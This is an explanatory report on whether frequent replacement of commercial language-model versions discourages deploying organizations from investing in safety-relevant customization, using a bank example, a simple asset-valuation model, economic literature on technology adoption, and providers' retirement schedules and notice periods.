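# Does rapid model turnover discourage organizations from investing in alignment-relevant customization?

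## What deployers customize and how models are replaced

Most organizations get large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, as a service that another company runs. A provider is a company that develops a model or sells access to it. A deployer is an organization that builds a product or internal system on a model, usually one it did not train. *Enterprises will deploy inference in-house — if they can* (Uptime Institute, 2026) expects few organizations to train their own models and most to rely on commercial models or on open-weight ones, whose weights (the numbers set in training that determine a model's answers) anyone can download. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 systems through interviews and found that 17 used closed commercial models.

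A deployer of a closed model never holds the weights. Its software sends text to the provider's servers and receives text back, and the provider decides which models those servers offer. The EU's AI Act defines "provider" and "deployer" differently (European Commission, *Article 3*). A company that puts an AI system into service under its own name is a provider even if the model inside came from elsewhere, and a deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority. A bank that builds an assistant on a rented model could be both under the Act, but in the sense used above it is a deployer.

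A bank might rent a model to answer customers' questions about cards, fees and transfers on its website. The model comes with the provider's general safety training, which does not cover the bank's identity checks or its rules on who may give investment advice. The bank has to add these itself. This work is alignment-relevant customization, a deployer's effort to make a model behave safely and as intended in the deployer's own setting. The bank builds all of this on one model version, a fixed release such as a dated snapshot that it can name in its code.

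### Four kinds of customization

The bank's effort can take four forms, which differ in cost and in carry-over, the share of an investment's value that remains after the model version changes.

An evaluation suite is a set of test cases and a way of scoring the answers, which the bank can reuse on another model. In one case, a caller might ask for her husband's balance, and the assistant passes if it declines and explains how he can grant her access. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes three types of grader: code, language models, and human reviewers. Each case needs several attempts because a model's answers vary from run to run. An assistant that follows an account privacy rule in 75% of attempts will follow it three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³).

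Anthropic recommends starting an evaluation suite with 20 to 50 simple cases drawn from real failures. Building a fuller suite can take much longer. The team behind Bolt, an AI agent that builds apps, took three months to set up its evaluation system, and two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed spent months collecting and labeling data because their regulated fields had no public test sets. Teams can use a suite to find a leak of account details before a customer does and, after a change of model, to find regressions, meaning cases that the old version handled well and the new one handles worse. The suite does not block these failures by itself.

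Most of a suite should carry over to a new model, since the bank's privacy rule stays the same whichever model it rents. The choice of cases goes out of date sooner. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* warns that as models improve, some cases stop distinguishing good performance from bad, so teams have to keep adding new ones from monitoring. Graders also go out of date when the models they run on are retired. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, a maker of customer-service software, chose a new model for a question-answering system. The automatic grader ran on Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic shut down on June 15, 2026, according to the list of retirements in *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026). The team can still calibrate its next grader against the answers that Verint's staff graded by hand.

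Much less of the work put into safety tuning carries over to a replacement model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a deployer's own data, which changes the model's weights. Safety tuning is fine-tuning meant to change how the model handles harmful, sensitive or forbidden requests and actions. The bank might assemble a few thousand conversations in which a customer presses for a stock tip and the assistant declines and offers an appointment with a licensed adviser. The bank hopes the assistant will then keep declining when a customer rephrases or insists. It pays for people to write and check the conversations, for the training, and for new tests afterward.

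When a model is replaced, an organization keeps its fine-tuning conversations but loses the tuned weights, because they are a modified copy of the base model and the provider keeps that copy in service only as long as the base. Kim's study of open-source applications that moved off retired models gives a rough idea of the difference in effort. Applications with a fine-tuned model needed a median of 693 added lines of code, compared with 6 for those that relied on a prompt alone. Only 62 applications were in the fine-tuned group, and Kim did not separate safety tuning from other kinds. An organization can also lose the service it would use to train a new model on the saved conversations. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, and its remaining active customers cannot start new training jobs from January 6, 2027.

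Written instructions are the cheapest of the four to start using. The bank's software sends them with each customer message, such as "answer only questions about the bank's products" or "never state a balance before the identity check." OpenAI trains its models to rank such developer instructions above what the customer types. Instructions can still grow long. Pan and colleagues found some of more than 10,000 tokens (word fragments), typically in customer-facing systems that need extensive guardrails.

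A guardrail is a filter, permission or check outside the model that limits what it receives, outputs or does. The bank could write its account-lookup code to return nothing until the customer has logged in, and could scan outgoing messages for card numbers. Instructions and guardrails together support what *OffTopicEval* (2025) calls operational safety, an assistant's ability to refuse requests outside its job while still helping with those inside it. A bank assistant that drafts a customer's divorce petition fails on this measure even if the petition is harmless.

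Ready-made filters may not cover a bank's needs. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested existing open-source guardrails on data from red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to provoke bad output, and found that they missed most of the finance-specific risks. The study covers investment management and capital markets, so its result does not transfer directly to a retail bank, but it suggests that the bank would have to build some filters itself, with help from its lawyers and compliance staff.

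Some parts of a single project carry over to a new model better than others. The login requirement works the same way whichever model sends the request. The wording of the instructions is less likely to carry over, because staff adjust it until one particular model follows it, and the next model may respond differently to the same sentence. Pan and colleagues report that prompts and even evaluations "lock onto specific model behaviors".

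The last kind is vetting knowledge, which is what a deployer has learned about how one model version behaves and fails, whether written down or held by staff. The bank's testers may know that the current version tends to quote last year's overdraft fee when a customer writes in Spanish, and may send those chats to a human. Some of this knowledge is recorded in approval files. At Verint, a model became a candidate only after internal vetting for training bias, privacy and compliance risk, licensing, operating cost and regional availability, and that vetting ruled out many models before the team ran any test questions. Vetting mostly takes expert time, and it lets the deployer keep a model away from situations in which it fails. Vetting knowledge also appears to be the quickest of the four to go out of date. The procedure and the list of things to check carry over, but each finding applies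 to one version, and only a new test can show whether it holds for the next.

### Safety work and other customization

Deployers also customize for accuracy, style, speed and cost, often with the same tools and staff. Gehrmann and colleagues note that practitioners commonly separate quality hazards, such as unreliable answers, from safety hazards, such as help with weapons. The two are hard to separate in the bank's case, because a wrong overdraft fee is an accuracy error that also costs a customer money.

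Most data on customization do not separate safety work from other work. Casey and colleagues compared models on correctness, refusals, style, response time and price as parts of one decision, and used the rate of wrong answers as a proxy for harm. Pan and colleagues report on prompting, tuning and evaluation, but not how much of this work concerns safety. Tsoy (2026) does separate safety investment in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a theoretical paper that models a provider and several competing deployers, with travel agencies' chatbots as the example. It measures safety investment as the number of data points each firm collects for safety training. This separation is an assumption of the model, and a real deployer's accounts are unlikely to show it.

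The mixture matters because the two kinds of work can conflict. *DataRx* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model for an ordinary task can leave it more vulnerable to harmful prompts. Earlier research had judged that well-meaning users were unlikely to cause this by accident, possibly because it used models that were safer to begin with and more cautious training settings. If the bank dropped a plan to tune its assistant for accuracy, the assistant might end up safer. A general decline in fine-tuning would therefore be weak evidence of a decline in safety work.

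### How one version gives way to another

Turnover is the replacement of model versions over time, whether the deployer chooses to upgrade or has to. Different kinds of turnover put quite different pressure on the bank.

The release of a better model doesn't change the bank's system if its code names a fixed version. OpenAI advises customers to fix production systems to a dated snapshot because even snapshots within one model family can give different results. If a deployer's code uses a floating name instead, the model can change without the deployer deciding to switch. For example, OpenAI's name "chat-latest" points to the newest model in ChatGPT for paying users. OpenAI changed the snapshot behind it on October 7, 2026, with regular updates to follow.

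The bank may then choose to upgrade. A migration is when a deployer moves a working system from one model version to another. If the migration is voluntary, the bank sets the timetable and can keep the old version until the new one passes the tests. Besides better answers, the motives listed by Casey and colleagues include lower cost, faster responses, and expansion into a region where the old model is unavailable. One team interviewed by Pan and colleagues kept older models running beside newer ones because a newer model can break an established workflow.

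When a provider retires a model version, the bank has to replace it on the provider's schedule. Deprecation is the provider's announcement that it will retire a version on a given date, retirement is the date after which it no longer serves that version, and the notice period is the time between them, which has ranged from two weeks to a year. (OpenAI calls retirement "shut down" or "sunset", and labels models "legacy" if it expects to deprecate them later.) Kim describes a commercial model as a service with an expiry date that the provider controls. After that date, every request fails, so the bank's assistant cannot answer unless the bank has switched to another model. With an open-weight model, the bank could keep the old version running, but it would have to operate the model itself or pay someone else to.

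Providers can retire tools as well as models. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform and stored prompts to shut down on November 30, 2026, so deployers that kept tests or instructions there had to move them even if their models stayed in service.

### The causal question

The bank decides how much to spend on customization before any of these events happens, so the decision depends partly on how long it expects a model to last. At Verint, the cycle of deprecation and migration has repeated roughly every 12 months. If the bank expects the same, and safety tuning would take three months to prepare, the tuned model would serve customers for about nine months. The bank might judge that too short and spend the money on tests and login checks instead, or it might tune the model anyway because a single leak of account records would cost more than the tuning.

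Expected turnover can also encourage investment. Anthropic argues that teams with evaluation suites can upgrade to a new model in days, while teams without them face weeks of testing. It gives no figures for this, and it benefits when customers adopt new models quickly. Goyal of Braintrust, a company that sells evaluation tools, advised teams at the 2025 AI Engineer World's Fair, a conference for practitioners, to maintain tests that current models fail so that they can recognize at once when a new release passes.

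If rapid turnover discourages investment, a deployer with the same product and risks will spend less on alignment-relevant customization when it expects a model version to stay in service for a shorter time. Alternatively, it might spend the same total but shift some of the money from safety tuning to evaluation suites. Expected time in service might also have little influence compared with the price of the work and the deployer's need for it.

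A direct test would compare investment by deployers who expect their models to last for different lengths of time, for reasons they did not choose. A provider could promise two years of service on a model version to randomly chosen customers and six months to the rest, then record each group's safety tests, tuning runs and review hours. A weaker substitute would be an unexpected change to one model's retirement date, such as Google's move in March 2026 of the Gemini 2.0 Flash shutdown from March 31 to June 1. Simply comparing deployers would mislead, because a bank that is very worried about harm may both customize more and seek out the provider with the longest guarantees. Deployers also differ in how much customization they need. Two teams told Pan and colleagues that off-the-shelf models already met their requirements, which would explain a lack of tuning regardless of how long they expected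 the models to last.

As of December 2026, no study appears to have tested whether organizations invest less in customization when they expect a model to be replaced soon. Kim's study comes closest and finds that longer notice is associated with earlier migration. But it measures when developers changed their code, which is little indication of how much they had invested beforehand, and a notice period starts only once the provider has announced the model's end. Tsoy derives levels of safety investment, but in a game that firms play once with a single model, so expected model lifetime is not a factor. The interviews by Pan and colleagues bear most directly on motive. Teams described fine-tuning as brittle to model upgrades and costly to repeat when versions change. However, they gave these reasons after making their choices, and the study had no comparison group that expected its models to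 last.

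## What investment theory predicts

No one has directly tested whether expected model turnover discourages customization, but economic theory gives some idea of how much it should matter and for which kinds. Economists have studied similar decisions about industrial equipment for decades. Rosenberg's *On technological expectations* (1976) argued that a firm's expectations about future innovation are an important and neglected influence on whether it adopts current technology. Keeping an old machine when a better one is on sale makes more sense if a factory's managers expect a much better one next year.

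The bank from the earlier example has a slightly different problem, since it has already rented a model and is deciding how much to build on it. Rosenberg's reasoning still applies, because a new model can shorten the time the bank benefits from that work.

### A simple model

Suppose the bank builds an asset, such as a set of tuned weights, that saves it b dollars a month in errors, complaints and staff review. Replacements of the model arrive at random, at an average rate of λ (lambda) a month, so λ is 1/12 if a version lasts 12 months on average. A share τ (tau) of the benefit carries over after each replacement, where τ is 0 if the asset is useless with the next model and 1 if it works just as well. The bank discounts future money at a rate of ρ (rho) a month because it could earn a return by investing elsewhere.

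Call the asset's value V. Over a month, the asset has to earn the bank its normal return on that value, which is ρV. The bank receives b. It also runs a risk λ that a replacement arrives and the value drops from V to τV, a loss of (1 − τ)V. Setting the normal return equal to the benefit minus the expected loss gives:

ρV = b − λ(1 − τ)V

Solving for V gives:

**V = b / (ρ + λ(1 − τ))**

With no turnover, the asset would be worth b/ρ, the value of a payment that never stops. Turnover adds λ(1 − τ) to the discount rate. For an asset with no carry-over and a model life of 12 months, it adds about 8.3% a month.

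This example uses invented figures: a benefit of $10,000 a month, a discount rate of 1% a month, and model lives of 12 and 6 months.

| Carry-over | Value at 12-month model life | Value at 6-month model life | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about $107,000 | about $57,000 | 47% |
| 90% | about $545,000 | $375,000 | 31% |

The portable asset loses more dollars but a smaller share of its value. It is worth about five times as much as the other asset when models last a year, and six to seven times as much when they last six months. Faster turnover should therefore make the bank favor portable work, even though it lowers the value of both assets.

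Whether the bank invests also depends on the cost. Suppose safety tuning doesn't carry over from one model to the next. If it costs $80,000, the bank should pay for it when models last 12 months but not when they last six. If it costs $40,000, it is worth doing in both cases, but the bank has to repeat it with every new version, spending about $40,000 a year with slow turnover and $80,000 a year with fast turnover. Faster turnover can thus raise yearly spending on cheap tuning while ending expensive tuning, so a researcher who looked only at annual budgets could miss the discouraging effect.

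The formula treats replacements as random, but providers usually announce retirement dates. A fixed life makes little difference to the asset's value on the first day, which is about $113,000 for 12 months and $58,000 for six, with no carry-over. It matters more near retirement, because the asset is worth only about $30,000 with three months left. A bank that knows the date should therefore tune soon after a migration or not at all.

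Preparation time takes up a larger share of a short model life. With the three months of preparation assumed earlier, a model with a 12-month life has nine months of use left when the tuned version enters service, worth about $86,000 on that day. A model with a six-month life has three months left, worth about $30,000. Halving the model's life therefore cuts the value by about two thirds rather than half, as it would without preparation time.

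### Assets that pay off at a replacement

The formula leaves out the benefit of an evaluation suite in catching regressions when the model changes. Let g be the gain from this at each replacement. The expected gain per month is λg, and the value becomes:

**V = (b + λg) / (ρ + λ(1 − τ))**

This assumes that g shrinks along with b as the suite goes out of date. If the model never changed, the suite would be worth b/ρ. If replacements came so fast that nothing else counted, it would be worth g/(1 − τ), the sum of a gain that shrinks by the same proportion with each replacement. Faster turnover moves the value from b/ρ toward g/(1 − τ), so it raises the value only if g/(1 − τ) exceeds b/ρ, or equivalently if **gρ exceeds b(1 − τ)**.

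This condition is hard to meet for a suite that the bank uses every day. With b at $10,000 a month and 90% carry-over, g would have to exceed $100,000 per replacement, or ten months of ordinary benefit. But suppose the bank rarely changes its assistant between migrations, so the suite brings in only $2,000 a month in ordinary benefit. The threshold then falls to $20,000. If the suite prevents $50,000 of losses at each replacement, halving the model's life raises the suite's value from about $336,000 to about $388,000.

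Anthropic's argument that teams with evaluation suites can upgrade faster implies that g is large. The theory supports this for deployers that use their tests mainly to check new models, but less so for those whose suites are valuable mostly for catching everyday mistakes. Turnover makes the suite more valuable by exposing the bank to regressions more often, so the suite's higher value doesn't mean that the bank gains from turnover.

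If refitting the suite for each new model costs c, the gain in the formula falls from g to g − c. With a refitting cost of $35,000, the net gain in the example is $15,000, below the $20,000 threshold. The suite's value then falls slightly when models last half as long, from about $177,000 to $169,000.

That calculation assumes the suite loses a tenth of its value with each model change, even after the $35,000 is spent. If the same money brought the suite fully up to date, carry-over would be 100%, and faster turnover would raise the suite's value whenever g was larger than c. In the example, the value would rise from $325,000 to $450,000. Evaluation suites therefore benefit from turnover only if they are cheap to maintain relative to the regressions they catch.

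### The option to wait

The formula compares investing now with never investing, but the bank could also wait. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made waiting central to investment theory in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). According to the summary of a National Science Foundation grant for testing their model on US factories, the model makes three assumptions: the firm cannot undo the investment, it is uncertain about costs and benefits but keeps learning more, and it can delay investing.

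Suppose tuning costs $60,000, brings in $10,000 a month, and doesn't carry over to the next version. In one month the provider will announce whether it will serve the current version for another 14 months or another two, and the bank thinks the two equally likely. Ignoring discounting, tuning now would bring in money for nine months on average, or $90,000, for a profit of $30,000. If the bank waits, it can tune only if the version has 14 months left, for a profit of $80,000, and otherwise spend nothing. Its average profit is then $40,000, so waiting is better even though tuning now would be profitable.

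If the provider had promised exactly nine months from the start, the bank would make $30,000 by tuning now and $20,000 by waiting a month. The model's average life is nine months with or without the promise, so only the uncertainty gives the bank a reason to wait. A provider could therefore encourage investment by committing to a retirement date, even without keeping its models in service longer.

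*The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe 2002) surveys the literature on when firms adopt new technology. In models where a technology keeps improving at uncertain times and a firm can adopt only once, the firm should wait for a larger gain than an ordinary comparison of discounted benefits and costs would require. The same is true if the firm can switch a limited number of times. One of the survey's examples of delay is the basic oxygen furnace, a 1949 breakthrough in steelmaking that accounted for only 12.2% of US steel capacity in 1968. One explanation in the literature is that firms waited for the technology to advance further.

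Balcer and Lippman (1984) studied a firm that faces a series of improvements and revises its expectations as time passes without a new one, in *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology*. The firm buys the best available technology once it has fallen far enough behind. If no advance comes for a while, it may buy a technology it had earlier turned down. A bank might behave this way if it took a long gap between model releases as a sign that progress had slowed. If its provider releases models on a regular schedule, though, a long gap means the next one is close, and the bank has more reason to wait.

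Balcer and Lippman also claimed that the faster a technology changes, the further a firm should let itself fall behind before buying. Kornish (1999), in *On optimal replacement thresholds with technological expectations*, found an error in their proof and gave a numerical counterexample. The claim is therefore not an established theorem, though it holds in some models under some assumptions.

Waiting to upgrade can also make customization last longer. Under the models in Adkins and Paxson's *Stochastic Equipment Capital Budgeting with Technological Progress*, managers who expect progress, or are very uncertain about it, should keep existing equipment longer before replacing it. A bank that delayed replacing its model version would get more use out of everything it had built for that version, until the version was retired.

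The theory of the option to wait seems to fit optional safety improvements better than basic requirements. Spending on tuned weights is hard to undo, as the theory requires, because the bank cannot sell the weights to anyone else. But the theory also assumes that the bank can delay, which is harder with safety work. If the assistant is already answering customers, it runs without the protection for as long as the bank waits. And if regulators or the bank's own lawyers require a safeguard before launch, the bank cannot postpone it without postponing the product.

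### Skill that transfers only in part

So far carry-over has been a fixed number. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996), in *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*, explain where it might come from for expertise. In their model, people get better at a technology by using it and lose part of that skill when they switch, losing more when the technological leap is bigger. The bank's vetting knowledge is the closest parallel.

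An earlier working paper, Jovanovic and Nyarko (1994), *The Bayesian Foundations of Learning by Doing*, gives the details. A worker has to choose a setting, and output is highest when the setting matches a target that the worker cannot see beforehand. The worker learns about the target with each use of the technology. Let x be the worker's remaining uncertainty. Leaving aside noise that practice cannot remove, expected output with the current technology is 1 − x. The next technology is γ (gamma) times as productive at the same level of skill, but the worker's uncertainty about it is αx + σ², where α (alpha) measures how far skill transfers and σ² is the new uncertainty from the change. Expected output after switching is γ(1 − αx − σ²).

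Suppose the new technology is 10% better (γ = 1.1), half of any gain in skill transfers (α = 0.5), and the change adds uncertainty of 0.15. An expert with no uncertainty left produces 1 by staying and about 0.94 by switching, so the expert stays. A less experienced worker with remaining uncertainty of x = 0.25 produces 0.75 by staying and about 0.80 by switching, so this worker switches and, over many rounds, can overtake the expert.

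These workers look only one period ahead. Karp and Lee's *Learning-by-doing and the choice of technology* showed that the novice cannot overtake the expert if both are patient enough, because patient people accept a temporary loss of skill for later gains and so upgrade more often. Deployers that plan for the long term may therefore choose to replace their models more often, and lose more version-specific knowledge as a result.

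Jovanovic and Nyarko separate general skill, which is useful with any technology, from specific skill, which is useful with only one. The bank's vetting procedure is mostly general and its findings about one version are specific, so the theory suggests spending relatively more on the procedure. However, this extends their model, in which a worker learns for free by working and can keep an old technology forever. The bank pays for its vetting and may lose the AI model to retirement.

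The link between the size of a leap and the loss of skill also affects the earlier calculation, because frequent replacements may each be small. Suppose that one large yearly change preserves half of an asset's benefit. If that change were split into two equal steps six months apart, each would preserve about 71%, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. With b at $10,000 and ρ at 1%, the asset's value would fall from about $194,000 to $170,000, or 12%. If each half-yearly step destroyed as much as the yearly one did, the value would fall to $107,000, or 45%. The number of releases is therefore a poor measure of turnover's effect unless we also know how much the releases differ, which is a question for the experiments on carry-over.

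### Evidence from older technologies

Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, tested Rosenberg's argument on printed circuit board manufacturers deciding whether to adopt surface-mount technology, a new way of assembling the boards. Weiss used a multinomial logit model, which estimates how a firm's characteristics affect the odds of each choice. According to Hoppe's summary, uncertainty about technological progress discouraged firms from adopting the version on offer. Firms with more skill and knowledge also tended not to adopt early, perhaps because they were better at gathering information and so gained more from waiting.

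A later study found weaker effects. Corrocher and Fontana (2006), in *Expectations, Network Effects and Timing of Technology Adoption*, surveyed 98 firms in Italy's computing services industry about their move from Ethernet, a standard for office networks, to the faster Fast Ethernet. Of these, 24 had adopted Fast Ethernet before Ethernet, 37 had upgraded within a year of adopting Ethernet, 14 had taken longer, and 23 had not upgraded. The firms rated on a four-point scale how much waiting for prices to fall, and waiting for the technology to mature, had influenced them.

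Firms that were waiting for lower prices were less likely to upgrade, and slower if they did. Waiting for the technology to mature had no significant effect on timing. Corrocher and Fontana explain that Fast Ethernet was already mature, so firms had few improvements to wait for. Fast Ethernet is therefore a poor match for language models, which are still changing quickly. The price result may be more relevant. If a bank expects tuning to become cheaper, it has a reason to delay regardless of how long its model will last.

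In the survey, firms that cared more about keeping new equipment compatible with old were less likely to upgrade late, although this result appeared in only some of the statistical models. Fast Ethernet worked with existing Ethernet equipment, so these firms could upgrade without losing much of what they had.

Luque (2000), in *An Option-Value Approach to Technology in U.S. Manufacturing*, used data on individual American factories to test whether the option to wait affects the adoption of three advanced manufacturing technologies. Factories were more likely to adopt them in industries where investments were easier to reverse and where demand and technology were less uncertain, as the theory predicts. These studies make it plausible that expectations about technology affect investment. But they measure whether firms bought a technology, not how much they spent on making it safe afterward.

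### Four rival answers

The theory allows four answers to the question of whether turnover discourages alignment-relevant customization. Each can be stated in the terms of the formula, and each predicts different data.

| Answer | Reason in the formula | What the data should show |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover discourages investment | A higher λ lowers the value of most assets | Among deployers with similar products and risks, those that expect shorter model lives do less for each version. Work drops off as a retirement date approaches. |
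| Turnover shifts investment to portable assets | A higher λ hurts assets with low τ most | Deployers that expect shorter lives do less safety tuning and put more into tests and guardrails. Their total effort changes little. |
| Other causes dominate | Differences in b and in cost outweigh differences in λ | Investment follows price, staff, regulation and the harm an error could do. Deployers that can keep a version indefinitely invest about as much as similar deployers that can't. |
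| Newer models make the work less necessary | b falls because the new model already behaves well | Deployers drop work when an untuned new model passes their tests, even if the old version is still available. Failures do not increase. |

More than one of these answers can be true. In the illustration, halving the model's life lowered the value of an asset that doesn't carry over to the next model by a factor of about 1.9. But a bank with ten times as many customers might gain ten times as much from the same asset. Differences in need between organizations could easily hide the effect of turnover, so a weak correlation between model life and spending would not show that turnover is harmless.

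Researchers cannot tell from total spending alone whether model turnover discourages investment in customization or shifts it toward portable work, which carries over to new models. A bank that drops an $80,000 tuning project and spends $20,000 on tests instead has both cut its spending and shifted toward portable work. To measure each effect, researchers would need data on spending for each kind of customization and on how well the remaining work protects customers. Tests and login checks may cover much of what the tuning would have done, or very little of it.

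Discouragement is also easy to confuse with a reduced need for tuning. A bank will be reluctant to pay for tuning if it expects a new model to make that tuning either useless or unnecessary, because the benefit ends in both cases. The difference matters a great deal to the bank's customers, who lose protection only if the new model doesn't behave well without the tuning. Running the bank's existing tests on the untuned new model would help distinguish the two cases.

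Organizations also have too little incentive to invest when third parties bear some of the harm, however long models last. Suppose that tuning prevents $20,000 of harm a month, half of which would fall on the bank and half on customers it never compensates. With a 12-month model life and no carry-over, the tuning is worth about $214,000 in total but only $107,000 to the bank. If it costs $150,000, the bank will not pay for it, although the total benefit exceeds the cost. Even if the model never changed, the bank would value the tuning at $1 million, half its full value of $2 million.

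Liability, regulation and reputational damage can make the bank bear more of the harm and so bring its spending closer to the right level. Hoppe notes that research on the timing of technology adoption has given far too little attention to welfare and public policy. Low safety spending is not by itself evidence that rapid turnover discourages investment, since deployers would spend too little on preventing harm to others even if their models were never replaced.

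## What retirement schedules and provider terms show

The calculations above used invented model lives of six and twelve months. Providers publish real retirement dates and the minimum notice they give, so a deployer can estimate how long its work on a model version will remain useful.

### Notice periods

OpenAI commits to at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, meaning one released for ordinary production use. The minimum is three months for image models and specialized variants, such as those built for coding. Notice can be as short as two weeks for preview models, which OpenAI advises businesses not to rely on. OpenAI may give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. Some customers can keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated computing capacity with OpenAI's sales team.

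OpenAI has not always given the full six months' notice. On October 14, 2026, it announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the smaller "mini" version of each would shut down three months later, on January 14, 2027. All four appear to be generally available models, and OpenAI lists no safety or compliance reason for the shorter notice.

According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. It gave about six months for some models in 2025, but every notice since December 2025 has been 60 to 62 days. Anthropic also publishes an earliest retirement date for each active model, about a year after release. Models can remain available after that date, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Its date was October 15, 2026, and it was still active in December.

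Google's terms depend less on a fixed number of days. Google Cloud announces a stable model's retirement date once it releases the next stable version, and blocks new access a month before that date. On the Gemini API, Google's separate service for developers, recent notice has been very short, including for two models that were not previews. On October 8, 2026, Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash, with no earlier warning in its release notes. Google gave two weeks' notice for Gemini 4 Argon, from December 1 to December 15, 2026, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements.

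When Google retires one of these Gemini models, it answers requests with a different model under the old name, so the bank's assistant could keep running without anyone at the bank noticing. The bank avoids an outage, but its findings about the old version no longer describe the model its customers are using. The new model may also come from a cheaper line. Releasebot reports that since December 1, Google has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Microsoft also upgrades many deployments automatically when it retires a model, though customers can turn this off and let the service stop instead.

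Cloud companies that resell models set their own terms. AWS's *Model lifecycle* covers models launched since September 7, 2026, on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models from many providers. Most models get six months' notice before retirement, and the rest get 45 days. Customers who leave a model idle for 15 days during the notice period may lose access to it. After the retirement date, customers can keep using the model only through a private arrangement with its provider.

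For models launched earlier, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* sets a minimum of 12 months in service and six months' notice, though the provider can charge more for at least the last three months. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed available on Bedrock in the US, Europe and much of Asia until October 14, 2026, four months longer than at Anthropic. But in some Asian regions, AWS lists only about five weeks, not six months, between the notice for Claude 3 Haiku and the model's retirement.

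Databricks, a data company that also resells models, seems to have shortened the notice it gives before retiring a model. In April 2026, Microsoft's *Generative AI models maintenance policy*, which covers Databricks on Microsoft's cloud, gave three months' notice for models billed by use and six for reserved capacity. By November, Databricks' *AI models maintenance policy* gave 30 or 90 days. The policy also covers open-weight models, so a deployer that rents one from a host can still be forced to migrate.

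These terms also differ in how much they reduce uncertainty, which gives deployers a reason to wait. Microsoft sets a generally available model's retirement date on the day the model launches. Anthropic's earliest retirement dates, which it calls tentative, are about a year after release. OpenAI's minimum covers only the next six months at any given time. If the bank needs three months to prepare its tuning, it is assured of only three months of use under OpenAI's minimum, worth about $30,000 in the earlier example. Most OpenAI models last much longer, but OpenAI doesn't commit to keeping the next one available that long.

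### How long models last

The table below gives the time from release to retirement for 11 models. For OpenAI and Anthropic models, the release date is taken from the version's name and can be slightly earlier than the public release. OpenAI has scheduled o3 and GPT-5 to shut down on December 11, 2026. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.7 Flash, the retirement date is the day Google began rerouting requests.

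| Model version | Release | End of service | Life in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | June 2023 | October 2026 | 40 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | May 2024 | October 2026 | 29 |
| o3-2025-04-16 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
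| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | May 2024 | May 2025 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | December 2026 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | October 2026 | 2 |

The lifespans of OpenAI's main models have fallen by more than half, but some earlier versions were also short-lived. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo was retired after 15 months, in September 2024, according to a developer's list of end dates in *Deprecation notice*, a forum thread about the 2026 shutdowns.

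Anthropic's three Claude 3 models from early 2024 lasted between 17 and 25 months. Its models with an end date that were released since the start of 2025 have lasted 12 to 15 months, with no sign of a further decline. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lasted longer than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Gemini 3.5 Flash lasted less than five months and Gemini 3.7 Flash only eight weeks.

A table of retired models exaggerates the decline in model lifespans, because a model released in 2026 can appear in it only if its life was short. Microsoft's schedule is better evidence because Microsoft sets each model's life in advance. As of June 2026, Microsoft gave 18 months to GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 but only 12 to GPT-5.2 and the main GPT models after it. In the earlier example, cutting a known model life from 18 months to 12 lowers the value of non-transferable tuning from about $165,000 to $113,000.

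Providers can release new models more often without retiring existing ones sooner. At least seven newer main versions, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6.1, came out during GPT-5's 16 months in service, but a bank that named GPT-5 in its code has to migrate only once. OpenAI's *Changelog* dates GPT-6 Sol to September 22, 2026, and GPT-6.1 Sol to a week later, but OpenAI had announced no retirement date for GPT-6 Sol by November. Counting releases would therefore greatly overstate how often deployers have to redo their work.

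Frequent releases make a migration harder to plan. In August 2026, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. A bank that had spent August testing GPT-5.6 Sol could still move to it, but would have less time to use it before it was retired. Microsoft waits until 90 to 120 days before a model's retirement to name an official replacement, because a better one may appear in the meantime.

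The important figure for the bank's investment is how long a model has left before retirement when the bank adopts it. If the bank had adopted Claude Sonnet 4.5 six months after release, the model would have had eight months left. Three months of preparation would have reduced the bank's usable time to five months.

### Whether providers kept their dates

Providers kept most of the retirement dates they had set for the second half of 2026. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30 as planned. OpenAI shut down its Assistants API, an older interface for building assistants, on August 26, a year after giving notice. By November, gpt-4-0613 and the other models due to end on October 23 were no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, which suggests they ended on time. OpenAI had not changed the December 11 shutdown date for GPT-5 and o3.

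There were exceptions. In August, OpenAI listed a text-to-speech model as having shut down on July 23, but in November it listed the same model as available until January 6, 2027. On September 18, Google wrote that its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would run until further notice. But it deprecated two of them, Pro and Flash, on November 2 and began rerouting their requests on December 1.

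A deployer may also struggle to find out when a model will be retired. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a forum thread, a developer with a fine-tuned version of that model asked Google to explain two conflicting pages, one giving a retirement date of October 20, 2026, and the other giving no shutdown date. A deployer in this position has good reason to put off further tuning until it gets an answer.

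### What happens to fine-tuned models

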